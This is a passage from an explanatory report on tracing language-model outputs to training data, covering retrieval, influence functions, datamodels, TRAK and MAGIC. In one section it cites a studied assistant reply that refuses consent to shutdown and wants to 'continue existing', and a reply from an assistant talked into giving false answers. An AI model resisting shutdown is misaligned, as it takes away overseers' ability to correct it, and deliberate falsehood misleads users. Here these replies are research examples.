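| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The baseline column reports the best result from eleven methods, chosen separately for each model and each way of asking, which favors the baselines. Nine of the methods use embedding search. The other two use MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, and their recall never exceeded 0.5 percent. BM25 was not among the eleven, so the study does not show how well it would have done.

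ScoringModel, the trained ranker, starts from a list of numbers for the answer and another for each document. Depending on the model under study, these are text embeddings, the model's own internal activations, or both. The ranker passes both lists through the same small two-layer network, takes the cosine similarity of the outputs and divides it by 0.05 to get a score *s*. In training it sees an answer with one true source and many wrong documents, and tries to lower this loss:

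loss = −ln [ exp(*s* of the true source) / (exp(*s* of the true source) + sum of exp(*s*) over the wrong documents) ]

If the true source has a similarity of 0.80 and a single wrong document has 0.70, their scores are 16 and 14, and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. The wrong documents include unrelated ones, close matches from an embedding search, and anti-documents, which train the ranker not to accept a document just because it is on the right topic.

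The researchers trained the ranker on answers about 80 percent of the articles and tested it on the rest. To train one for a real corpus, an auditor would first need thousands of answers with known sources. On the four altered ways of asking, ScoringModel beat the best baseline by 26.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B but by only 2.4 for TinyLlama, the smallest model.

SteerFuse needs no such training. It uses the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads. SteerFuse estimates how the answer's probability would change if a little of a document's average activation were mixed into the activations from which the model produces the answer. Testing this directly for every document would be slow, but for a small mixture, calculus gives the approximate effect as a product of two vectors. One is the document's average activation, which can be stored. The other is the direction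 in which the activations would have to move to make the answer's tokens more likely. SteerFuse approximates this direction by adding up the rows of the model's output layer that belong to those tokens.

This score is noisy, so SteerFuse combines it with an embedding search, which accounts for about 96 percent of the benefit of the combination. The activations helped most on questions with swapped words, adding about 7.5 points, but SteerFuse still trailed the best baseline on those questions.

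Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but does not establish that the document caused it. In their study, the models were trained on several versions of each article, and any of them could have been the source of the fact. SteerFuse estimates the effect of an intervention on the trained model's activations, so it does not directly estimate what would have happened if the document had been missing from training.

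### Models that name their own source

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to output dataset tags, so no search is needed. They give each training dataset a tag and show the model every example in two forms, once as an ordinary question and answer and once with a special debug token at the start and the dataset's tag at the end. When a developer adds the debug token, the finished model outputs a tag along with its answer. Otherwise it answers normally.

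Mo and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. They compared the tags with four outside methods, which had to work out the dataset from the answers of a model trained without tags. These figures are averages over the five datasets:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
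|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Embedding search (SBERT) | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuned classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The small classifier beat DebugLM on both models, and even counting shared words came within two points of it. DebugLM did better in harder settings. Converting the questions to multiple choice cut the answers to one letter, which left the outside methods almost no text to use, while DebugLM kept most of its accuracy. It also did well with finer tags, such as one for each of 199 invented authors. When an answer needed facts from two sources, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten samples more than 99 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for the classifier, though that test did not penalise extra tags.

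The tag names a dataset, so it cannot identify the article about Marr. A correct tag also doesn't show that the model learned the answer from that dataset. The main test used questions held out of training and counted a tag as correct if it named the dataset the question came from. A model can get these right by recognising the kind of question. Asked about Marr, it might output the tag for medical text in all four histories, and there is no tag for "none of these". Developers also have to add the tags during training, and Mo and colleagues note that someone could train a model to output misleading ones.

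### Measuring how new a text is

Embedding search can also estimate how far a text lies from everything in the corpus. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this for the SmolLM and SmolLM2 models, whose pretraining data is public, in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. For each output, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks by embedding. They then cut the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and used a second model, ColBERTv2, to compare each piece with the retrieved chunks token by token. They divided each piece's best score by the median score of comparable human text from outside the corpus. A result of 1 means that a piece is as close to the training data as typical human writing, and a lower result means it is more novel.

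For open-ended writing, the models continued 1,210 Reddit texts and scientific papers. SmolLM's continuations scored about 1, and SmolLM2's scored a little higher. Text that the models wrote without a prompt was closer to the training data. On questions the models answered correctly, instruction-tuned models (post-trained on sample instructions) generally scored as more novel than their base versions. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters replied that it is not harmful, which scored 4.88. The tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system, which scored 0.51.

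These scores are weak evidence of where a claim came from. The reply "I have no comment", to a question about the model's family, scored 4.18, presumably because it is a stock phrase. A person who judged which answer was more novel in each of 149 pairs matched the method's ranking 83 percent of the time, but novelty here includes phrasing and detail. Davydov and colleagues say the scores are suited to comparing groups of texts, not to making claims about provenance.

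### The missing "no source" answer

A ranked search returns documents even when none of them contains the claim. If nothing in the corpus linked Marr to misconduct, BM25 would still return her staff page or the documents that best matched "hospital", "suspended" and "falsifying", and an embedding search would return the most similar story about another doctor. Recall at 10 can't measure this weakness in DataDignity, because every FakeWiki question has a source among the candidates.

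A low top score does not show that a claim has no source, because the scores have no fixed meaning. Davydov and colleagues found that even human text absent from the corpus got similarity scores that varied systematically with its length and subject. An entailment check can return no match, but this can mean that no source exists, that the search missed it, or that the judge wrongly rejected it.

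*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) shows how easily the three get mixed up. The system checked 3,082 claims against the Wikipedia part of an Olmo training mix and labelled 30.4 percent of them hallucinations. It looked at only the top five passages for each claim, which the researchers acknowledge were often only partly relevant. They report no comparison with human judgments and no test of other thresholds.

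The share of "no source" answers that are wrong depends on how common each kind of claim is. Suppose a system finds the source for 70 percent of reproduced falsehoods and wrongly accepts a document as the source for 5 percent of fabricated claims. Given 500 of each, it returns "no source" for 150 reproduced falsehoods and 475 fabricated claims, so 24 percent of its "no source" answers are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 claims were reproduced, the share would be 56 percent.

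To calibrate a cutoff, researchers would need a test set of claims with known sources, similar claims known to have none, and near misses such as anti-documents. They would set the cutoff on one part of the set and measure false matches and missed matches on another, preferably for each type of claim. FakeWiki could supply some of this material. If researchers trained a model on half of its articles and asked about the other half, most of the model's wrong answers would be fabricated claims.

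The corpus would also need to be realistically large. If an unrelated document had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cutoff, a collection the size of FakeWiki would seldom produce a false match, but OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents would produce about 3,200 false matches per claim.

None of these studies supplies such a cutoff. Davydov and colleagues come closest by measuring the scores of human text that is not in the corpus. But they use the median, so about half of that text scores above it. A text can also be absent from a corpus that still contains its claims. Using a different set of human answers also reversed the order of two of their models. Li and colleagues list calibrated confidence as future work.

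### Cost

| System | Corpus | Preparing the corpus once | Tracing one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (Ruckdeschel and colleagues) | 32.9 billion tokens | 0.22 hours; 128 gigabytes | 0.39 seconds per query |
| InfiniSearch (Ruckdeschel and colleagues) | 32.9 billion tokens | 1.22 hours; 326 gigabytes | 32.7 seconds per query, plus 20.8 to filter the results |
| Embedding search (Davydov and colleagues) | Pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2 | About 8,000 hours on a graphics processor and 800 on ordinary ones; 20 terabytes | Roughly 3 seconds on a graphics processor and a minute on ordinary ones |

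The last figure divides the total computing time for one set of questions by the 1,910 answers in it. InfiniSearch's times exclude the time taken by the language model that suggests synonyms. BM25 takes far less computing time on this corpus, but Ruckdeschel and colleagues say that no BM25 index of pretraining size is available for comparison and that building one would cost too much. FASTTRACK adds a GPT-4 call for every 15 candidates it checks. DebugLM adds nearly all its computation during training, when each example appears twice, and tracing then takes one extra token.

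A search identifies the reworded history of the Marr claim if it finds the article and confirms that the article supports the claim. It can identify the copied history in the same way. No document passes this check in the merged and invented histories, which are hard to tell apart unless the search also finds the separate records that the model combined. An empty result doesn't rule out the reworded history, because the search may have missed the article.

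## How influence functions score training documents

Influence functions estimate a document's causal influence on an output, meaning how the loss on that output would change if the document had weighed slightly less in training. Text search and claim search instead look for documents that support a claim. Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how much a result depends on a single data point.

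### The smallest case

Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model has one parameter, θ, which estimates their mean. Let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 5. Without the 9, it would be lowest at θ = 3, so the actual change in the estimate is −2.

The influence formula predicts this change without recomputing the mean. Each loss has gradient θ − x, so at θ = 5 the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4. They sum to zero, so θ stays at 5. Without the 9, the other two gradients would move θ down until they summed to zero. How far it moves depends on the curvature, the rate at which the average gradient changes as θ moves, which is 1 here. The formula divides the missing gradient by the curvature and by the number of examples, which gives −4 / (1 × 3) = −1.33.

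| Number left out | True change in the estimate | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | −2 | −1.33 |

The predictions are too small because the formula is a linear approximation. It takes the rate at which the estimate first changes as the 9 loses weight, and applies that rate until the weight reaches zero. If the 9 lost only a tenth of its weight, the formula would predict a change of −0.133, close to the actual −0.138.

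All three predictions are too small by one third, so they still rank the numbers correctly. For the mean of N numbers, the shortfall is 1/N of the true change, which is negligible for one document among billions, but neural networks introduce larger errors.

### The formula for a language model

A language model has billions of parameters, and an investigator wants to know about the loss on one output. The formula becomes:

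influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training document and q is the *query*, meaning the prompt together with the output under study. The last term, ∇L(d), is the document's gradient. It has one number for each parameter, which is how the loss on the document would change if that parameter rose slightly. H is the *Hessian*, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry is how fast the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter changes, averaged over the training data. In the example of the mean of three numbers, H was the single number 1.

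Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, replaces the earlier division by the curvature and converts the document's gradient into a shift of the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the query's gradient, ∇L(q), gives the change in the loss on the output. The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products summed. Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in loss if the document had been missing from training.

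Suppose the output in the small example is 6. At θ = 5 its gradient is −1, so the influence of the 9 is −1 × 1 × −4 = 4, and the predicted rise in loss is 4 / 3 = 1.33. The true rise is 4, from 0.5 to 4.5, because the loss curves upward as θ moves away from 6.

A positive score means that the document made the output more likely. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score because the original version measured the effect of adding weight to a document (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). Like any comparison of losses, the score applies to the output's exact wording, not to the claim it expresses.

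### Replacing the Hessian

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 49 billion billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*). The Hessian may also have no inverse, because many settings of a large network fit the data equally well, which makes the curvature zero in some directions. The curvature can also be negative where training stopped early. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix* and add a small constant, the *damping term*, to its diagonal. The Gauss-Newton matrix is computed as if the model's predictions changed linearly with the parameters, so its curvature is never negative, and the damping term removes the zeros.

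This matrix is as large as the one it replaces. Earlier work avoided inverting it by approximating the answer iteratively. This often took thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and had to be repeated for every output. Current methods approximate the matrix or leave it out.

**Gradient similarity** leaves out the curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly. Suppose a model had one parameter for grammar, which every document helps to determine, with a curvature of 100, and one for facts about Lena Marr, with a curvature of 1. Real networks do not separate grammar from facts this neatly. The query's gradient is 1 for both parameters. An unrelated document has a gradient of 10 for the grammar parameter, and the article about Marr has a gradient of 2 for the other. Gradient similarity scores the unrelated document 10 and the article 2. Dividing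 by the curvature changes the scores to 0.1 and 2.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stores a simplified version of the matrix, treating each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, the gradient at each token is the product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs, so EK-FAC stores one table of how the inputs vary together and another for the output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables have 17 million in total.

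Combining the tables in this way assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent. The eigenvalue correction partly makes up for that by taking the main directions of variation from the two tables and measuring how much the gradients actually vary along each combined direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that EK-FAC was about as accurate as the repeated-step method and far faster when there were several outputs to trace.

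**TrackStar** compresses the gradients so that a computer can store one for every document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built it for a model with 8 billion parameters. It processes each gradient as follows:

1. It divides every entry by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already recorded, so that a few parameters with large gradients do not dominate.
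2. It multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients.
3. It corrects for curvature with a table of how the compressed gradients vary together. Part of this table comes from the queries, so that features shared by all of them, such as the template of a question, count for less.
4. It scales the result to length 1, because some documents have such large gradients that they would rank high for every query.

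The score is the product of two such vectors. After the last step, the score no longer estimates a change in loss and is used only to rank documents. In Chang and colleagues' tests, TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding documents that affected a prediction, but BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact.

These scores split into a part for each token, so the effect of the curvature correction is visible within a single document. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the completion "Wilmington" in a sentence about the city where Michael Jordan went to school. The training paragraph names the city once. EK-FAC gave the highest score to the beginning of the city's name and almost nothing to the text after the school's name. Gradient similarity ranked the word "in" first and spread its scores over the whole paragraph.

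All these methods also depend on the choice of loss. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the standard loss gives a gradient near zero for any token the model predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact in question.

### Which question the scores answer

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the parameters. Neural networks have no single best setting, and developers usually stop training before reaching a best setting. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the resulting mismatch between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

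Three of the five parts of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining arise because the two measure different things. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes small changes to the trained ones. The formula's damping term also holds the parameters near their trained values. And if training stopped early, more training would change the network even with no document removed, so retraining mixes the effect of the removal with the effect of extra training. The other two parts are calculation errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse. In networks for several tasks, including a small language model, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch.

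Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does estimate, and called it the *proximal Bregman response function*. It describes how the finished model's parameters would change to fit one document a little worse, with penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the parameters far. Before the document loses weight, the finished model's parameters are by construction already optimal for this objective, so the result excludes changes that further training would have made.

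In a test on networks that classify handwritten digits, influence scores matched the proximal Bregman response much more closely than they matched retraining from scratch. The test removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. Across five networks, the scores' correlation with retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, while their correlation with the proximal Bregman response ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

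Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. The difference may not matter much for finding mislabelled examples. But an auditor of the Marr claim wants to know whether a model trained without the blog post would have made the accusation. The score instead estimates how the loss on the accusation would change if the finished model fitted the blog post slightly worse and otherwise stayed nearly the same. Grosse and colleagues also define influence this way, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations that happen inside a network during training.

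Someone who controls the training run can get closer agreement with retraining. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with 400 retrained copies of a small language model. The correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC, 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of training. MAGIC needs the run's intermediate states, which outsiders seldom have for a pretrained model.

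### The first runs on large models

Until 2023, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. That year, Grosse and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC had made the curvature calculation practical, but every candidate document still needed its own gradient. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much computation as pretraining, and they would have had to repeat it for each output.

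The researchers tried two shortcuts. The first pre-selected the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, using a variant of BM25. This took little computation, but it excluded any document that had influenced the output without sharing its vocabulary. The second compressed the gradients of many queries, held them all in memory and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. This let the researchers scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, scanning 5 million sequences would find as many highly influential ones as the word filter did.

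As the models grew, the most influential training sequences matched the query less by wording and more by theme. In one query, an AI assistant refused consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the top sequences contained the words "continue existing" in unrelated settings, such as a passage about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal talks with its crew before a departure, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of this query in the smallest model, but had more in each larger one. Model size made less difference for simple factual queries, where the 100 most influential sequences often contained the fact at every size.

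In another query, an assistant that a user had persuaded to give wrong answers said that the singer Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada and had made Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, the top 50 sequences all shared keywords with the answer, such as the band's name. For the largest, they were political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. A word search would probably not have returned most of these, which resemble the documents behind the invented history of the Marr claim.

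Any single sequence usually had little influence. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence in training would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. None of the eight outputs the researchers plotted had a sequence with a score that high, and they concluded that many sequences had contributed to each output.

Word order also mattered. A sequence had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. An article that describes a doctor's suspension for falsifying data before naming Lena Marr might therefore score close to zero for a question that begins with her name, even though the article states the claim.

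These findings rest largely on examples that the researchers selected and read. The researchers also set aside sequences in which a few tokens carried nearly all the influence, treating them as probably spurious. The shutdown and Bieber replies came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from smaller models without post-training. The scores can suggest pretraining sources for such a reply, but they leave out anything post-training contributed.

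### Cost

Choe and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a whole corpus costs about as much as one pass of training, often more than $1 million. One way to spread this cost over many outputs is to store compressed gradients, so that tracing a new output becomes a search for similar vectors. But compressing each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would ordinarily take a random matrix of 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, needs about 1 gigabyte because it compresses a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, before multiplying them. On a corpus of 1 billion tokens, it was up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC.

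TrackStar's corpus was much larger, with 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take up about 48 terabytes, and the full gradients nearly 6 million terabytes.

Even that corpus is only about a thirty-seventh of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured speeds that allow a rough estimate of the time needed to score all 5.93 trillion tokens. On four Nvidia H200 graphics processors, their software ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 7-billion-parameter model at 83.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second, or about 43,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the scoring would take about 153,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or six days on 1,000 processors. It would cost about $460,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. For a model with 110 billion parameters,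 the same calculation gives 2.3 million GPU-hours.

| Approach | Corpus | Preparing the corpus once | Tracing one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC on a sample (Grosse and colleagues) | About 5 billion tokens | Fitting the curvature once per model | A gradient for every sequence, shared among many outputs |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 160 billion tokens | A gradient for each of 365 million documents; about 48 terabytes | One gradient and a comparison with every stored vector |
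| Compressed EK-FAC, estimated from Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 5.93 trillion tokens | Fitting the curvature once per model | About 153,000 GPU-hours, shared among many outputs |
| Stored vectors of TrackStar's size, estimated | 5.93 trillion tokens, in sequences of 512 | A gradient for every sequence; about 1.5 petabytes | One gradient and a search of 11.6 billion vectors |

Because of sharing, going from one output to 16 raised the running time of compressed EK-FAC only from 58 to 59 seconds in a test on a small model. Compression can reduce accuracy, though. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B by comparing the scores with the effect of removing single sequences from a short further training run. Full EK-FAC took 3,444 seconds and reached a correlation of 0.40, while the compressed version took 126 seconds and reached 0.30.

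Stored gradients also work for only one set of parameters, so each new version of a model needs new ones, while a single text index of the corpus serves every model trained on it. For this reason, researchers still often score only a sample of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues, whose largest corpus had only 5.6 billion tokens, scored 5 million sentences from it because scoring everything would have taken too much compute.

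Influence scores could help separate the merged and invented histories of the Marr claim, which tend to be hard to tell apart by search. If the model merged the records of two doctors, those records should rank near the top. If it invented the claim, many stories about other doctors should each have a small score. The scores alone cannot confirm that the claim was copied or reworded, because a document can rank high without stating the claim, so someone has to read the document.

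## Datamodels and retraining without the suspected source

Influence scores describe small changes to a finished model. The direct way to test whether a document caused an output is to train a second model without that document and compare the two models.

The developer repeats the whole training run with the document's weight in the loss set to zero, so that every other document keeps its place in the training order. Suppose the loss on the Marr sentence is 12 for the original model and 20 for the model trained without the blog post. The difference of 8 means the sentence is about 3,000 times (e⁸) less likely under the retrained model. The auditor can also ask each model about Marr a hundred times and count the accusations, whatever their wording.

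The test requires a full training run for each suspect, which Yu and colleagues call prohibitive for large models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They planted texts about invented entities in one experiment and answers to benchmark questions in another. The experiments altered 1.8 percent of the data in total. The run reproduced the results of five earlier studies, and a test for interference between the experiments found very little. An auditor might likewise remove the suspected sources of ten unrelated claims in a single run, though Bordt and Pawelczyk mostly planted text and did not test the removal of documents already in the corpus.

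### Two runs on the same data differ

Training starts from random parameters and processes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the original model generates the accusation against Marr and the retrained one does not, the difference may be due to chance.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the size of this effect of chance. They trained small image classifiers ten times on a full training set and ten times without each training image in turn. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05, and if no image had any effect, the average would be about 0.5.

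| What differed between runs | Average p-value, handwritten digits (150 training images) | Average p-value, CIFAR-10 photographs (500 training images) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the training images | 0.025 | 0.487 |

For the photographs, the effect of removing one image could not be distinguished from the noise. Model design also mattered. On the digits, when only the order varied, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer, which is more complex. Some pairs showed a stable effect in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those. Their training sets were tiny, and a single example usually matters even less in a larger set, although a rare text can be an exception, as the language-model results below show.

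Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but it can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and measures how removing an example changes the whole distribution. In a small regression task, removing one example moved the average prediction most, and removing a different one changed the distribution most. Removing the second example shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

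The same could happen with the Marr claim. Suppose every model trained with the blog post gave the claim a probability of 10 percent, while half the models trained without it gave 20 percent and the other half almost zero. The average would be about 10 percent either way, so an auditor who looked only at averages would clear the post, even though it had made the probability consistent across models.

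### Datamodels

If every suspect needs many runs, it makes sense to use the same runs for all of them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with image classifiers. They drew many random subsets of the training set, trained a new network on each, and recorded each network's output on the test image of interest. They then fitted a simple function, the datamodel, that predicts the output from a list of which training examples the subset contained:

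g(S′) = θ₀ + θ₁·1₁ + θ₂·1₂ + … + θ_d·1_d

Here S′ is the subset and d is the number of training examples. The term 1ⱼ is 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 otherwise, and the weight θⱼ is the estimated effect of including example j. For a language model, the output could be the log probability of a claim. Suppose the datamodel for the Marr sentence had θ₀ = −30 and weights of 12 for the blog post, 3 for Marr's staff page and 0 for everything else. It would predict −15 for a model trained on both pages and −27 for a model trained without the blog post.

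The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that an output depends on relatively few examples. A fit on 300,000 networks without the penalty was less accurate on new subsets than a fit on 10,000 networks with it.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 1.5 million on random tenths. The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outputs of networks trained on new random halves. That figure pools many test images, some of which are easy for every network, which probably raises it. In a harder test, they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images and retrained, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. For about half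 of the test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images made new networks misclassify the image on average.

The usual measure of success for such predictions is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which works for any method that gives each training example a score:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, train models on each, and record their output.
2. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
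3. Rank the subsets by actual output and by predicted output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
4. Average the result over many outputs.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. With four subsets, a prediction that swaps two neighbours in the ranking scores 0.8. Since the LDS depends only on order, a method can score well even if its estimates of effect sizes are badly wrong.

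### Counterfactual memorization

Hundreds of thousands of training runs are out of reach for language models. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used a smaller pool and a simpler calculation. The *counterfactual memorization* of a text is the expected gain in a model's performance on the text from having it in the training set:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

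They measure performance as the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Suppose researchers train eight models on random quarters of a corpus, and two of the quarters contain the blog post. Those two models predict 70 and 66 percent of its tokens, an average of 68. The other six predict 30, 34, 26, 30, 32 and 28 percent, an average of 30. The counterfactual memorization of the post is 0.68 − 0.30 = 0.38. A page of standard legal wording might score 0.68 when it is in the training data and 0.65 when it is not, because many other pages contain the same wording. Its memorization would be only 0.03.

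For each of three corpora, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents, so any one document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of 300. The ranking of documents by counterfactual memorization was already fairly stable with 96 models. One news item written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and stock-market articles generated from a template scored below 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Newer work still refers to counterfactual memorization, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition.

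The same 400 models also show how one document affects another text. *Counterfactual influence* uses the same subtraction but measures performance on the second text, so for the Marr case it would compare how well models predict the accusation with and without the blog post. The largest effects came from near-copies:

| Training document | Text tested | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News report on an archaeological dig | The same report at an almost identical web address | 0.378 |
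| News report on a book by Pope Benedict XVI | Nearly the same report on another site | 0.121 |
| Report on an ice hockey game | Another site's report, slightly reworded | 0.067 |
| Report on a recall of turkey meat | Another site's report on the recall, with fewer details | 0.036 |

Below 0.02, the researchers saw no relationship between the paired texts. The reworded history could therefore be hard to detect this way, since the article about Marr shares few words with the model's sentence and its effect might be too small to distinguish from noise. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between texts that share meaning but not wording, but their experiments could not test this.

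### TRAK: a few models instead of thousands

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, set out to approach the accuracy of datamodels with far fewer training runs. TRAK replaces the neural network with a much simpler model for which statisticians already know how to estimate the effect of removing an example. It has five steps:

1. **Linearize the model.** Close to its trained parameters, a network's output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the parameters. TRAK treats this relationship as exact. Each training example's gradient then serves as a list of features, and the network becomes a logistic regression, a standard model that predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features.
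2. **Project the gradients.** TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, as TrackStar does, to shorten it to a few thousand numbers.
3. **Solve the regression.** TRAK calculates a score for each training example with the formula below.
4. **Average over several models.** Each model trains on a different random subset of the data.
5. **Remove small scores.** TRAK sets scores below a cutoff to zero and moves the rest towards zero by the same amount.

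The score of training example i for an output q is:

score(i, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(q) and φ(i) are the shortened gradients, and Φ is the table of these gradients for the whole training set. The middle term has the same role as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. The probability the model assigns to the correct answer for example i is pᵢ, so the last factor gives a low score to examples the model already predicts with near certainty.

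On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with five training runs and 20 checkpoints from each. Across four tasks, one of them with a small language model, it was about as accurate as datamodels and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. An LDS of 0.355 is far better than chance but too low to support a confident statement about one document. Like TrackStar, TRAK does worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact.

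### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one training run

Datamodels and TRAK predict what a new model would do on average. The auditor of a deployed chatbot may instead want to know what this particular model would have done. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the difference matters by splitting the expected error of any prediction into two parts:

error = (prediction − average output over runs)² + variance of the output between runs

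A better method can shrink the first part, but no method that uses only the data can shrink the second. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the output depends only on the weights of the training documents. Their method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how the output responds to a small change in each document's weight. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the finished model's parameters and works backward through the training steps. At each step it records how much each document in that batch contributed, then computes the gradient for the step before. Adding up the contributions gives an influence score for every document.

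Ilyas and Engstrom checked MAGIC's predictions by removing a random 1 percent of the training data and retraining with the same starting weights and data order. The LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the derivative is accurate only for small changes.

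For the language models, these tests covered fine-tuning but not pretraining. MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change to a document's weight causes a small change in the result. Many standard recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether this kind of attribution is valid depends on the recipe. One remedy is to run a few hundred ordinary steps before measuring, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the documents in those steps.

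MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one output on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many outputs, MAGIC becomes the slower method, because its running time grows with every output while theirs hardly changes.

### When ten documents make the same claim

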